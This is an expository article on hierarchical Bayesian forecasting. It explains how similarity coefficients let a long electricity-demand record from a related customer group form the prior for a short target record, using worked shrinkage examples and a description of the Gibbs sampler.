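# Borrowing strength across related datasets through similarity coefficients in hierarchical Bayesian forecasting

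## Forecasting from a short record with the help of a longer one

Borrowing strength means improving an estimate for one dataset with data from related ones. Forecasters often need to do this when they have a short record of the population they want to predict (the target dataset) and a much longer record of a similar population (the source dataset). The short record cannot support a forecasting model by itself, and the long record describes a different population. Hierarchical Bayesian methods combine the two by using the source to form a provisional belief about the target, then updating that belief with the target's own observations. *Construction of an informative hierarchical prior for a small sample* (Launay, Philippe and Lamarche, 2018) develops a version for French electricity demand that rescales the information from the source with unknown multipliers called similarity coefficients.

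### A seasonal model with too little data

An electricity company must generate almost exactly as much as its customers are using at every moment, so it forecasts demand day by day. Sometimes it must do so for a customer group that it has only recently begun to record separately. Launay and Lamarche, who worked in the research division of the French company EDF, tested such a case. Their target record ran from December 2009 to June 2010 and had 125 usable days after they removed holidays and days with special tariffs. Their source record, for a similar but not identical group of customers, went back to July 2004 and had 1,099 usable days.

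Launay and colleagues' model has a separate equation for each of the 48 half-hours of the day. Each equation multiplies a seasonal level by a factor for the type of day (weekday, weekend) and adds a heating effect, which rises linearly as the temperature falls below a threshold of roughly 15°C. The seasonal level is a sum of sine and cosine waves that repeat every year or every fraction of a year, plus offsets for periods such as holidays. They say that a model this dependent on the calendar typically needs four or five years of data before it forecasts well.

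They also tested the model with less data, fitting it to the target data alone from the last 12, 10, 8 or 6 months of 2010 and each time forecasting January to June 2011. The errors are root mean squared errors (RMSE) in megawatts, and the last column gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE).

| Months of target data | RMSE on the fitted months | RMSE on the forecast | MAPE on the forecast |
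| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 663 | 763 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 606 | 1,509 | 3.2% |
| 8 | 473 | 8,892 | 16.7% |
| 6 | 461 | 90,357 | 224.4% |

As the record gets shorter the fit improves and the forecast falls apart. Statisticians call this overfitting: the model has enough freedom to match the accidents of the data it has seen, and those accidents do not recur. (The 12-month row is better than a need for four or five years would suggest, though it rests on a single half-year of forecasts.)

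Launay and colleagues traced most of the damage to the seasonal coefficients, and trigonometry shows why. The shortest record runs from July to December. Over those months, the sum of a constant, a half-yearly wave and a quarterly wave can match, to within 13% of its amplitude, a yearly wave that peaks at the start of October. At the start of April, however, the sum is back near its peak while the yearly wave is at its lowest, so the two differ by almost twice that amplitude. Because the two are barely distinguishable in six months of data, the fitting procedure can add a large amount of one and subtract a similar amount of the other to match small irregularities in autumn demand. The resulting discrepancy is about fifteen times larger in spring than in autumn.

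### Prior, posterior and forecast distribution

The model's unknown parameters, written θ, are the sizes of the waves, the holiday offsets, and the slope of the heating effect. A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution over θ that describes what the analyst believes before using the target data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood (the probability of the observed data under each possible θ) and rescales the product into a probability distribution called the posterior.

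Forecasting takes one more step. For every value of θ the model implies a distribution for next month's demand. The forecast distribution is the average of all of these, weighted by the posterior:

p(future | data) = ∫ p(future | θ) · p(θ | data) dθ

The spread of the forecast distribution includes both day-to-day noise and the remaining uncertainty about θ. When the record is short, the uncertainty about θ can be much larger than the noise.

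Almost any reasonable prior leads to nearly the same posterior when there are several years of observations, but the choice of prior matters a great deal when there are only a few months. An analyst who wants to add no outside information can choose a non-informative prior, which is so spread out that the estimates depend almost entirely on the data. Such a prior does nothing to prevent overfitting. Launay and colleagues used one for the fits in the table above, intending it as an equivalent of maximum likelihood, the standard non-Bayesian method.

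An informative prior can help when the record is short, provided that its information is right. Often the analyst knows roughly where the information should come from but not how much to trust it. A hierarchical prior suits this situation because the analyst can treat some of its settings, called hyperparameters, as unknown and give them a prior of their own. The analyst might believe that the target group's heating slope is near the source group's without knowing how near. The distance then becomes a hyperparameter, which the data help to estimate along with the other parameters.

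### Separate, pooled and partially pooled fits

The simplest approach to two related datasets is to fit each separately, but for the target this produces the very poor forecasts in the table. The forecaster can instead pool the datasets, treating them as samples from one population with a single set of parameters. Pooling solves the shortage of data, but in the electricity case nine tenths of the days would come from the source, so wherever the two groups of customers differ, the pooled fit would mostly describe the source's customers rather than the target's.

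One way to use the source is to take its posterior, unchanged, as the prior for the target. The survey *Bayesian Transfer Learning* (Suder, Xu and Dunson, 2023) shows that, for parameters that the two datasets share, this gives the same answer as pooling all the data with equal weight on every observation. Launay and colleagues reject this approach because a long source record produces a very narrow posterior, and a few target observations cannot pull the estimate away from it, even when the target's true value lies elsewhere.

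Partial pooling gives estimates that lie between the separate fit and the pooled one. Moving an estimate away from its own data towards a shared or borrowed value is called shrinkage, and forecasters arguably use too little of it. In *Hierarchies Everywhere*, Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping (2022) use the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's distinction between an inside view, which treats a problem as unique, and an outside view, which relies on statistics from similar cases. Hollyman and his coauthors think that most quantitative forecasting is biased towards the inside view. When the same kind of model is fitted to many similar series, some of the variation among the fitted parameters is only estimation error, and shrinking the parameters towards a common value would reduce that error.

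Too much shrinkage also does harm. If the source differs enough from the target, borrowing makes the forecast worse than using the target data alone. Suder and colleagues, among others, call this negative transfer, and they treat how much to borrow as the central question of their field.

### The one-parameter case

The trade-off is easiest to see when θ is a single number, say the target group's average demand in some unit. The target record gives a sample mean whose sampling variance is v. The source record is long enough to fix the source group's mean almost exactly. Suppose the analyst's prior for the target's true mean is a normal distribution centred on the source mean with variance τ². Bayes' rule then weights each of the two means by the inverse of its variance, and the result simplifies to

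posterior mean = w · (target mean) + (1 − w) · (source mean), with w = τ² / (τ² + v)

The posterior variance is w·v, which is never larger than v.

Suppose the target mean is 92, the source mean is 100 and v = 40. If τ² = 40, the two means get equal weight (w = 0.5) and the estimate is 96. If τ² = 10, the weight on the target drops to 10/50 = 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2 × 92 + 0.8 × 100 = 98.4.

| τ² | Weight on the target, w | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
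| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (pooling) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 98.4 | 8 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 96 | 20 |
| 360 | 0.9 | 92.8 | 36 |
| unlimited (separate fit) | 1 | 92 | 40 |

The data are identical in every row, so the estimate ranges from 92 to 100 only because of τ², the assumed dissimilarity between the two populations. The last column is also somewhat suspect, because a small τ² makes the estimate look precise whether or not the populations are alike.

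The shortcut from the previous section, which uses the source posterior as the prior, fits into the same formula. Suppose the source has ten times as many observations as the target, equally noisy, so that the source mean has a sampling variance of 4. This variance takes the place of τ², so the weight on the target is 4/44, or one eleventh, and the estimate is 99.3. Averaging all the observations together gives the same number. Because the 4 reflects only noise in the source, the shortcut makes no allowance for a real difference between the populations.

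τ² can be estimated from the gap between the source and target means, but one gap is very weak evidence. Before the target mean is observed, its squared distance from the source mean has an expected value of τ² + v. The observed gap is 8, so subtracting v = 40 from its square gives an estimate of 24 for τ², which would make w equal to 0.375 and the posterior mean 97. However, a gap of 8 is unremarkable if τ² is zero, since the standard error of the target mean is about 6.3, and also if τ² is 100. A forecasting model has many parameters, each with its own gap between source and target. Together those gaps carry some information about how alike the two datasets are, and similarity coefficients are one way to extract it. Most of the work on borrowing strength is about learning τ² or a quantity with the same role.

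### Where the idea comes from

Insurers used a version of the formula long before its theory was developed. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, traces it to a 1918 paper by Whitney on setting premiums. A small group of policyholders has too few claims to estimate its risk well from those claims alone, so the actuary takes a weighted average of the group's experience and that of a larger class. The weight on the group's own experience, w in the notation above, is called its "credibility".

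Charles Stein considered n separate quantities, each observed once with normal error of variance 1. The usual estimate of each quantity is its own observation. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved, surprisingly, that for three or more quantities some other rule has a smaller expected total squared error whatever the true values are, even if the quantities are unrelated. His heuristic argument is that noise adds about n to the squared length of the vector of observations, so it makes sense to shorten that vector. Stein had believed that the usual estimate could not be beaten, and he thanked John Tukey and Herbert Robbins for helping to change his mind.

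Near the end of his paper, Stein made a proposal close to the forecasting problem, which was to shrink towards the result of a previous experiment instead of an arbitrary point. If each component of the earlier result had variance a², the expected error per component falls from 1 to about a²/(a² + 1), which is w·v from the formula above with v = 1 and τ² = a². He noted that the method works even when a is unknown, because with many components it can be estimated from the distance between the two results. Stein assumed that both experiments measured the same true values, so his a² represented noise in the earlier experiment, not real differences between populations. Later methods mainly had to add an allowance for such differences.

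In 1961 Stein and his graduate student Willard James published an explicit formula with a simple shrinkage factor and derived its expected error. The formula is guaranteed to lower the total expected squared error when there are at least three quantities to estimate, or at least four if the estimates are shrunk toward the average of the observations.

Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, credits Tukey with the phrase "borrowing strength" and illustrates it with an ordinary regression. Of 157 volunteers who had their kidney function tested, only one was 55 years old. To predict the score of a new 55-year-old, most statisticians would use the line fitted to all the volunteers, borrowing strength from the 156 of other ages. Tukey also applied the idea in a team that predicted election results for the American television network NBC from early returns. Fienberg (2011), in *Bayesian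 Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings*, reports that the team's hierarchical model stayed in use through the 1980 presidential elections, though nobody published that version of it.

Dennis Lindley and Adrian Smith gave the idea its Bayesian form in their 1972 paper *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*. They derived the same inverse-variance average by assuming that the unknown quantities are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst's beliefs about them would not change if someone shuffled their labels. They placed a distribution over the quantities and another over that distribution's parameters, which they called "hyperparameters". They also warned that exchangeability is a substantive claim. In a field trial that includes both established control varieties and experimental ones, for example, an analyst should not treat all the varieties as exchangeable.

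In the best-known demonstration, from 1975, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris applied Stein's method to baseball. They used the averages of 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. The method shrank each player's early average about four-fifths of the way towards the group average of 0.265. By Efron's account, its total squared error was less than a third of the error from using each player's own early average. Efron and Morris also tried the method on two other problems, one of them estimating the prevalence of toxoplasmosis, and in all three its error was less than half that of the usual estimate.

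Shrinkage reduces the total error but may not improve the prediction for every player. Roberto Clemente, one of the best hitters of his time, had an early average of 0.400. The method predicted 0.294 and he went on to bat 0.346, so the shrunken prediction was too low by about as much as the raw average was too high. Efron calls this the Clemente problem, in which the prediction for an exceptional case is pulled too far toward those for its ordinary neighbours. Stein had already pointed out that a lower total error must come with a higher error for some components. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) describes an early remedy, the "limited translation" estimators that Efron and Morris proposed in 1972 so that estimates for exceptional cases would depend less on the group. The problem matters to a forecaster with one target dataset, because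 a lower total error over a large collection does not help if the target is the exceptional case.

In 1983 Morris listed applications of shrinkage to census estimates of income in small areas, quality control at Bell Laboratories, law school admissions and false fire alarms in New York. In each, shrinkage predicted new data better than the traditional method. He had picked documented successes, so the list shows that shrinkage can work but not how often it fails.

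All of these analysts had to deal with the unknown τ². Efron and Morris estimated the amount of shrinkage from the 18 batting averages and put the estimate into the formula as if it were exact. Robbins had named this approach empirical Bayes. A fully hierarchical analysis gives τ² a prior and averages over its plausible values. Morris thought the choice secondary, because most of the benefit comes from having a second-level model for the parameters at all. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) makes a similar case against recent work that credits the estimation step with gains that come from the hierarchy. The choice does matter when there are few comparisons. Eighteen players give a tolerable estimate of how much players differ, but the single gap in the worked example was compatible with τ² values of both 0 and 100. Launay and colleagues had one source and one target, and they put priors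 on all their hyperparameters.

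## How similarity coefficients turn the longer dataset into a prior

Launay and colleagues first fit the forecasting model to the source alone and keep only a summary of the result. They then build the target's prior from that summary by multiplying the source's estimate of each parameter by an unknown similarity coefficient.

### Fitting the source

The source fit uses a non-informative prior, flat for the parameters in θ and proportional to 1/σ² for the variance σ² of the daily noise. The source record is long enough that the prior's exact form hardly matters. The analysts keep the posterior mean μ, which lists the source's estimate of each parameter, and the posterior covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each estimate, and the other entries show how the errors in each pair of estimates vary together.

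In his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian methods for electricity load forecasting*, Launay (2012) also tests the method on simulated data, using a version of the electricity model with 18 parameters apart from σ². The method reduces four years of daily source data to the posterior's 18 means and 171 variances and covariances. These would fully describe the posterior if it were exactly normal, and with a long source dataset it should be close to normal. The heating effect is the doubtful part of the model, because it has a kink at the threshold temperature and the usual proofs don't apply. In *Construction of an Informative Hierarchical Prior Distribution*, Philippe (2012) presents a theorem she proved with Launay and Lamarche, which shows that the posterior for this part's slope, threshold and noise variance approaches a normal distribution as the record lengthens.

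Launay preferred to assume nothing about how noisy the two groups are, so the target's noise variance σ² has its own non-informative prior instead of one based on the longer dataset.

### The layers of the target's prior

The prior for the target's parameters has three layers:

θ | k, l ~ N(Kμ, Σ/l), with K = diag(k)

k_j | q, r ~ N(q, 1/r), independently for each parameter j

q ~ N(1, σ_q²), l ~ Gamma(a_l, b_l), r ~ Gamma(a_r, b_r)

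Here "~" means "has the distribution", the vertical bar means "given", and N(m, V) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance V.

K is a diagonal matrix of the similarity coefficients, so the entries of Kμ are k₁μ₁, k₂μ₂ and so on. If the source's heating slope is −3 and its coefficient is 0.8, the prior for the target's slope is centred on −2.4. The covariance scale l controls how tightly the prior is concentrated around these centres. At l = 1 the prior keeps the source's variances, and at l = 0.25 it quadruples them. Because l divides every entry of Σ, it doesn't change the correlations.

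The coefficients are not known in advance, so the middle layer treats them as draws from a normal distribution whose mean q is the overall similarity and whose standard deviation 1/√r is the spread. The mean captures a difference shared by all the parameters, and the spread captures how much the difference varies between them. With q = 0.5 and a spread of 0.02, nearly all the target's parameters are about half the size of the source's. With q = 1 and a spread of 0.5, the target matches the source on average, but individual parameters can easily be 50% larger.

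In the top layer, q has a prior mean of 1 because the analysts expect the datasets to be alike. The gamma distribution is a common choice for quantities that must be positive. With shape a and rate b, it has mean a/b and variance a/b². Launay chose these forms because their algebra keeps the sampling algorithm simple. The normal distribution in the first layer would permit impossible values, such as a negative factor for Sundays, so he truncates it at the model's limits.

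Comparing parameters makes it possible to estimate q and r from a single source and a single target. The simulated model has 18 parameters to compare, the same as the number of batters in Efron and Morris's example. The analyst must treat the coefficients as exchangeable. Lindley and Smith warned that this is a substantive claim, and it can fail in a very ordinary case.

Suppose the target group is half the size of the source group and otherwise identical. Its ten seasonal coefficients and heating slope are then half as large, while the six day-type factors and the threshold temperature are unchanged. The true similarity coefficients are 0.5 for eleven parameters and 1 for seven, with a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.24. The model would treat the groups as quite dissimilar, although a single multiplier on the eleven scale-dependent parameters accounts for the whole difference.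 Dividing each record by its average demand before fitting would remove most of the problem.

### Two simpler routes

Using the source posterior as the target's prior would be simpler, but that prior is so narrow that a short target record barely changes the estimate, and a longer one changes it only slowly. In the running example, the target mean is 92 (variance 40) and the source mean is 100. If the source mean has a variance of 1, the estimate is 99.8, and ten times as much target data would lower it only to 98.4. The target record would have to be as informative as the source to bring the estimate halfway between the two means, and by then the forecaster would have no need to borrow.

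Another option is a joint model, which estimates both sets of parameters at once. Launay and colleagues decline it because, they say, it would require fairly precise knowledge of the link between the two datasets, and they assume that the similarity is not obvious. This argument is not very strong, since their own prior also specifies a link, and Bouveyron and Jacques had earlier linked two regressions with multipliers of the same kind. An analyst could write θ ~ N(Kθ^H, …), where θ^H denotes the source's unknown parameters, and fit everything together.

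In the two-stage version, the analyst fits the source once and can reuse μ and Σ for any number of targets, and a badly matched target cannot distort the source's estimates. The target's data also cannot improve those estimates, but they would add very little when the source has 1,099 days and the target 125.

The prior's covariance is also a little crude. If each target parameter were exactly k_j times the corresponding source parameter, the covariance between parameters i and j would be k_i k_j Σ_ij, but the prior uses Σ_ij/l. The right l makes the two match when all the coefficients are equal (l = 4 for a half-size copy), but no single value of l matches every covariance when the coefficients vary.

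### Averaging over the coefficients

The layered form hides how strong the prior is, because the k_j are themselves uncertain. Averaging over them gives a formula that is easier to read. Since K is diagonal, Kμ equals diag(μ)k, which is how Philippe's slides write it. The coefficients can be split into their common mean and independent deviations, k_j = q + δ_j, where each δ_j has variance 1/r. Then

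θ = qμ + diag(μ)δ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, Σ/l)

The deviations δ and the error ε are independent normal quantities, so their variances add:

θ | q, r, l ~ N(qμ, Σ/l + diag(μ)²/r)

This prior is a rescaled copy of the source with a tolerance added. For parameter j, the tolerance has standard deviation |μ_j|/√r, so it is proportional to the size of the source's estimate. At q = 1, the variance Σ_jj/l + μ_j²/r plays the role of τ² in the previous section's one-parameter formula, and l and r together determine how far the estimate shrinks towards the source.

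Suppose q = 1 and l = 1, and the source data give an estimated level of 100 with variance 1 and an estimated heating slope of −3 with variance 0.04. With a spread of 0.1, the prior variance is 1 + (0.1 × 100)² = 101 for the level and 0.04 + (0.1 × 3)² = 0.13 for the slope.

| Spread, 1/√r | Prior standard deviation of the level | Prior standard deviation of the slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
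| 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 10.05 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 50.01 | 1.51 |

The row for a spread of zero shows the shortcut that Launay and colleagues reject. Raising the spread to 0.1 makes the prior for the level ten times wider. In the running example, the target's weight is then 101/141, or 0.72, and the estimate is 94.3 instead of 99.8.

The table also shows why the prior needs both l and r. A spread of 0.1 adds much more uncertainty about the level than the source's own estimate does, but for the slope the two contribute similar amounts. Lowering l to 0.25 therefore raises the level's standard deviation only from 10.05 to 10.20, but raises the slope's from 0.36 to 0.50. When the source estimates a parameter to within a small fraction of its size, l hardly matters unless the spread is very small.

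A prior like this should stop the overfitting described earlier, in which the fit to a short record inflates one seasonal wave and cancels it with others. One of the wave coefficients in Launay's simulation is 27. With a spread of 0.1, its prior standard deviation is about 2.7, so inflating it tenfold would put it about 90 standard deviations from the centre. Six months of data are not enough to tell the waves apart, but the prior keeps each one near its own value.

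### Tolerance in proportion to size

Making the tolerance proportional to μ_j conveniently lets one spread serve for megawatts, degrees and day-type factors. But it also makes the prior depend on choices unrelated to electricity.

A parameter that the source estimates at exactly zero has no tolerance, since any coefficient times zero is zero, and the target's value can then differ from zero only through Σ/l. As a result, the prior on the seasonal waves depends on which day counts as the start of the year, even though that choice changes neither the data nor the source's fitted curve. The model describes each wave by a cosine part and a sine part, and their sizes depend on the start day. Suppose a yearly wave has amplitude 5 and peaks on day zero, so its cosine part is 5 and its sine part is 0. With a spread of 0.1, the wave in the target can be about 10% higher or lower, but its peak cannot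 move. If the analyst starts counting an eighth of a year later, both parts have size 3.54 and a tolerance of 0.354, so the height varies by about 7% and the peak can move by about four days.

The heating threshold has a similar problem, because the width of its prior depends on the temperature scale. In the simulation the threshold is 14°C, so a spread of 0.1 allows 1.4 Celsius degrees either way. In Fahrenheit the threshold is 57.2°F, and the same spread allows 5.7 Fahrenheit degrees, or 3.2 Celsius degrees. How much this matters depends on how well the target data determine the parameter. An analyst who adopts the method should check the threshold and the smaller wave coefficients first.

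### Mean, variance and the source's correlations

Averaging over q, l and r as well gives the moments of the whole prior:

mean of θ = μ

variance of θ = E(1/l)·Σ + E(1/r)·diag(μ)² + σ_q²·μμᵀ

E(1/l) is the prior mean of 1/l, and μμᵀ is the matrix whose entry for parameters i and j is μ_i μ_j. The μμᵀ term comes from uncertainty about q, which all the parameters share because q multiplies each of them.

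With gamma priors, E(1/l) equals b_l/(a_l − 1), and the corresponding formula holds for r. Both formulas require a shape above 1; otherwise the variance is infinite. The mean requires only a shape above 1/2 for both l and r. Launay and colleagues state the moments as Property 4 in the March 2014 revision of their preprint, without these conditions.

Their Property 5 concerns correlations. If the source's estimates of the level and the slope tend to err in opposite directions, it would be useful for the target's prior to keep that pattern. Given k and l, the prior keeps it exactly, because Σ/l has the same correlations as Σ. Property 5 makes a broader claim about the prior after averaging, and gives two situations in which that prior keeps the source's correlations.

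When σ_q² and E(1/r) are both close to zero, the claim is right: only E(1/l)·Σ is left, and multiplying a covariance matrix by a number does not alter its correlations. They also claim it for a source record that grows without limit, and this looks wrong. Their proof takes Σ divided by the number of source observations to converge to the Fisher information, a measure of how much each observation reveals about the parameters. In that case Σ would grow with the record and swamp the other terms. But Σ measures uncertainty, and a remark in the same preprint treats it as the inverse of the information, which shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate. The terms in μ are then all that remain, and the correlation between any two parameters tends to

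±σ_q² / (σ_q² + E(1/r))

with a plus sign if the source's two estimates have the same sign and a minus sign if they do not. No trace of the source's correlations is left in this expression.

The level and slope illustrate how quickly the source's correlations fade from the prior. Suppose σ_q = 0.1, E(1/r) = 0.01 and E(1/l) = 1, and the two estimates have a correlation of −0.6 in the source. The prior correlation is then −0.47, and it would be −0.43 if the source's correlation were +0.6. Both values are close to the limit of −0.5, with source estimates that are accurate to within 1% for the level and 7% for the slope.

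This probably does little harm to forecasts, because the analysis uses k, l and the parameters together, never the averaged prior by itself. Still, a long source record contributes mainly its estimates μ, and it contributes less through Σ as it gets longer.

### The values used for the top layer

Launay sets σ_q = 100, a_l = b_l = 0.001 and a_r = b_r = 0.000001, and Philippe lists the same values. All the shape parameters are far below 1/2, so this prior has neither a mean nor a variance, and Properties 4 and 5 do not apply. Apart from the cut-offs, it is still symmetric about μ, so μ_j is the prior median of parameter j.

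These settings are extremely vague. With a standard deviation of 100, the overall similarity q has about a two-in-three chance of lying between −99 and 101. The density at q = 2 is 99.995% of the density at q = 1, so centring the prior on 1 has almost no effect. The assumption that the datasets are alike comes instead from the middle layer, where all the coefficients share one q and one spread.

The gamma priors are nearly flat on a logarithmic scale. A spread between 1 and 0.1 has about the same prior probability as one between 0.1 and 0.01, and this continues down to a spread of about 0.001. Toward larger spreads, the priors extend almost without limit. More than 99% of the probability for l lies below 1, much of it at values so small that they would make the source worthless. This does less harm than it might seem to, because a tiny l spreads the prior for θ so thinly that the values that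 fit the target have almost no prior probability, and Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of such an l.

Launay wanted a procedure that an analyst could apply without retuning it for each case, so he chose not to tighten the prior on q, though he notes that someone confident in the similarity could. He found that even larger prior variances hardly changed the posterior means and variances. This is somewhat reassuring, but he reports no check of tighter priors, and an analyst with a very short target record might be more interested in their effect.

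With priors this close to flat, the product of prior and likelihood may have an infinite total, in which case no posterior distribution exists. The appendix to the version that Launay and colleagues published in the journal *TEST* rules this out, provided that the regressors are not redundant and that the target has more observations than its number of seasonal coefficients plus one. The proof relies on the normal and gamma priors having finite totals themselves, which a completely flat prior on log r would not have. The condition is weak. In the simulated model, with ten seasonal coefficients, twelve days could satisfy it, which is too little data to forecast a year's demand on its own.

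### The same recipe for other models

Launay and colleagues present the electricity prior as one case of a general recipe. The analyst picks a family of distributions for the target's prior, each member of which corresponds to a set of numbers λ. An operator T takes a distribution and returns its λ. Applied to the source posterior, T extracts the numbers that the analyst wants to keep, and a diagonal operator K multiplies each of them by an unknown coefficient:

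λ for the target's prior = K · T[source posterior]

In the electricity model, the family is normal, so λ consists of a mean and a covariance matrix. K multiplies each entry of the mean by its own k_j and the whole covariance matrix by 1/l. The source posterior need not belong to the chosen family, because T can use the posterior's moments, as it does here.

The method is simplest with a conjugate family, where a prior from the family always leads to a posterior from the same family, so T requires no approximation. Suppose the data are daily counts of calls to a repair service, with a constant average rate, and the source has 1,200 calls in 400 days. With a standard non-informative prior, the posterior for the rate is Gamma(1200, 400), which has a mean of 3 calls a day and a standard deviation of 0.09. K multiplies 1200 and 400 by separate coefficients. If both are 0.05, the target's prior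 is Gamma(60, 20), which still has a mean of 3 but has a standard deviation of 0.39, as if the source had only 20 days of data. A power prior discounts a source record in the same way. If the coefficients are 0.06 and 0.05, the mean rises to 3.6.

The meaning of a similarity coefficient depends on what it multiplies. In the electricity model, a coefficient of 0.05 would mean that the target's parameter is about a twentieth of the source's, but here, multiplying both gamma parameters by 0.05 leaves the expected rate unchanged and discards 95% of the evidence for it. The coefficients also need a different prior, because gamma parameters must be positive and a normal prior allows negative multipliers. An analyst could instead describe the same distribution by its mean of 3 and its 400 days of evidence. One coefficient would then rescale the rate and the other would set how much the source counts,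 much as k_j and l do for electricity.

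## How the short dataset updates the coefficients and the forecast

In the electricity model, the target's record has to inform 40 unknowns: the 18 parameters θ, their 18 similarity coefficients, the noise variance σ², and q, r and l. Bayes' rule gives the joint posterior density of all 40 up to a constant, but there is no formula for the average of each one, so Launay and colleagues simulate a large sample from the posterior and compute the averages from it.

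### Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling replaces one difficult draw of 40 numbers with a series of easy ones. Starting from any permissible values, the sampler redraws one unknown, or a small group of them, from its distribution given the data and the current values of all the others. It then does the same for the next group until it has completed a cycle through all the groups. Each cycle starts from the values the previous one produced. Under mild conditions, the distribution of the draws converges to the joint posterior distribution as the cycles continue. Analysts discard the early cycles, called the burn-in, because they still depend on the starting values.

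With normal and gamma priors, every parameter group except the heating threshold has a standard conditional distribution that a computer can sample from directly. The threshold needs a more general method, a Metropolis step.

### One cycle, step by step

The cycle begins with the noise variance. The sampler subtracts the demand that the current θ implies from the actual demand on each of the N target days, and draws

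σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(N/2, ½ · sum of squared residuals)

With 125 days, the draw typically falls within about 13% of the average squared residual.

The next draw is for r, which sets the spread of the similarity coefficients. With d parameters,

r ~ Gamma(a_r + d/2, b_r + ½ · sum of (k_j − q)²)

Because a_r and b_r are tiny, r is near the reciprocal of the coefficients' mean squared distance from q. If the coefficients typically lie 0.1 from q, r is around 100. With 18 coefficients, the gamma shape is about 9, so the standard deviation of the draw is about a third of its mean, and the spread is estimated only roughly.

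The overall similarity q comes from a normal distribution with

mean = (1/σ_q² + r · sum of k_j) / (1/σ_q² + r·d), variance = 1 / (1/σ_q² + r·d)

This is an average of the prior mean of 1 and the 18 coefficients, weighted by precision (the inverse of variance). With σ_q = 100, the prior has a weight of 0.0001 and the coefficients have a combined weight of 1,800, so q is approximately the average of the coefficients, with a standard deviation of 0.024.

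The covariance scale l follows:

l ~ Gamma(a_l + d/2, b_l + ½ · (θ − Kμ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − Kμ))

The product in the second argument is the squared distance between θ and the rescaled source estimates, in units of the source's uncertainty and adjusted for its correlations. If the gaps are about as large as that uncertainty, the product is near 18 and l is near 1. Larger gaps make l smaller, which loosens the prior.

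The sampler then draws all the similarity coefficients together from a normal distribution with

precision P = rI + l·diag(μ)Σ⁻¹diag(μ)

mean = P⁻¹ (rq·1 + l·diag(μ)Σ⁻¹θ)

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The terms with r pull every coefficient towards q. The terms with l pull coefficient j towards θ_j/μ_j, the factor that would turn the source's estimate into the target's current value. The balance depends on how accurately the source fixes each parameter. Take the level and heating slope from the previous section, where the source's estimates are 100 with variance 1 and −3 with variance 0.04, and ignore their correlation. If q = 1, r = 100, l = 1, and the target's current values are exactly half the source's, the level's coefficient has mean 0.505 and the slope's has mean 0.65. The source's estimate is proportionally less accurate for the slope than for the level,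 so the model puts part of the gap in the slopes down to error in that estimate.

The target's demand figures affect r, q, l and k only through θ, which the sampler redraws next, in three blocks and a single step. The forecasting equation is linear in each block when the others are fixed, though it is not linear as a whole. For the seasonal coefficients, for example, the sampler subtracts the current heating effect from demand, multiplies each wave and offset by the factor for that day, and regresses the remaining demand on the result. It then combines the least-squares estimate with the prior for the seasonal coefficients given everything else, weighting each by its precision. It treats the heating slope and the day-type factors the same way, but truncates the draw for the factors so that they stay positive and sum to at most one.

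Launay's thesis misprints the covariance of each least-squares estimate as σ²M′M, where M is the matrix of regressors. It should be σ²(M′M)⁻¹. Under the printed formula, more data would make the estimate less certain.

The sampler updates the heating threshold u last. Moving u changes which days count as cold, so its conditional distribution has no standard form. The sampler proposes a new threshold by adding a random normal step to the current one, then compares the posterior densities at the two values. It always accepts a more probable threshold, and accepts one that is half as probable half the time. If it rejects the proposal, it keeps the current value for another cycle. Launay and colleagues tune the step size during the burn-in and then fix it.

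This scheme is simple but can be slow, because k and θ tightly constrain each other. For example, with the settings used above and a level of 100 about which the target has no data, the prior allows θ to range over about 10 units in either direction. But given k, θ can move only about 1 unit from 100k, and given θ, k can move only about 0.01, so both change slowly. With q, r and l fixed, about 200 cycles are equivalent to one independent draw. Launay typically ran 500,000 cycles, which at that rate amount to about 2,500 independent draws.

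### From draws to a forecast

Each cycle leaves a complete set of parameter values θ⁽ᵐ⁾. To forecast a future day, the analyst computes the demand that each set implies for that day's date and temperature and averages the results:

forecast = (1/M) · sum over m of f(θ⁽ᵐ⁾)

This average approximates the mean of the forecast distribution, which is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. To get a range, the analyst adds random noise with variance σ²⁽ᵐ⁾ to each of the M values and takes percentiles of the results. The similarity coefficients don't appear in the calculation because θ already reflects their influence.

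Averaging the forecasts from all the draws can give a different result from forecasting with the average parameters. Suppose half the draws put the heating threshold at 13°C and half at 15°C, the slope is −3 units per °C, and tomorrow will be 14°C. The forecast includes no heating in half the draws and 3 units in the other half, for an average of 1.5 units. Using the average threshold of 14°C would give no heating.

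### Parameters that the target observes well

When the target has plenty of data on a parameter, the prior and q have little effect on the estimate. Suppose the source's level is 100 and the target's own estimate is 52 with variance 4. With a spread of 0.1 and l = 1, the prior variance is 101, as in the previous section, so the weight on the target's estimate is 101/105, or 0.96. The updated estimate is 53.8 if q = 1, which puts the prior centre at 100, and 51.9 if q = 0.5, which puts it at 50. A prior centre that is wrong by a factor of two therefore moves the estimate by less than 2 units.

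The difference grows as the target's own estimate gets noisier.

| Variance of the target's estimate | Weight on the target | Updated level, q = 1 | Updated level, q = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.96 | 53.8 | 51.9 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 75.9 | 51.0 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 90.3 | 50.4 |
| unlimited (no data) | 0 | 100 | 50 |

In the last row, the estimate is q times the source's value. A forecast for a season the target does not yet cover depends heavily on parameters like this one.

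### Reaching unseen parameters through the shared mean

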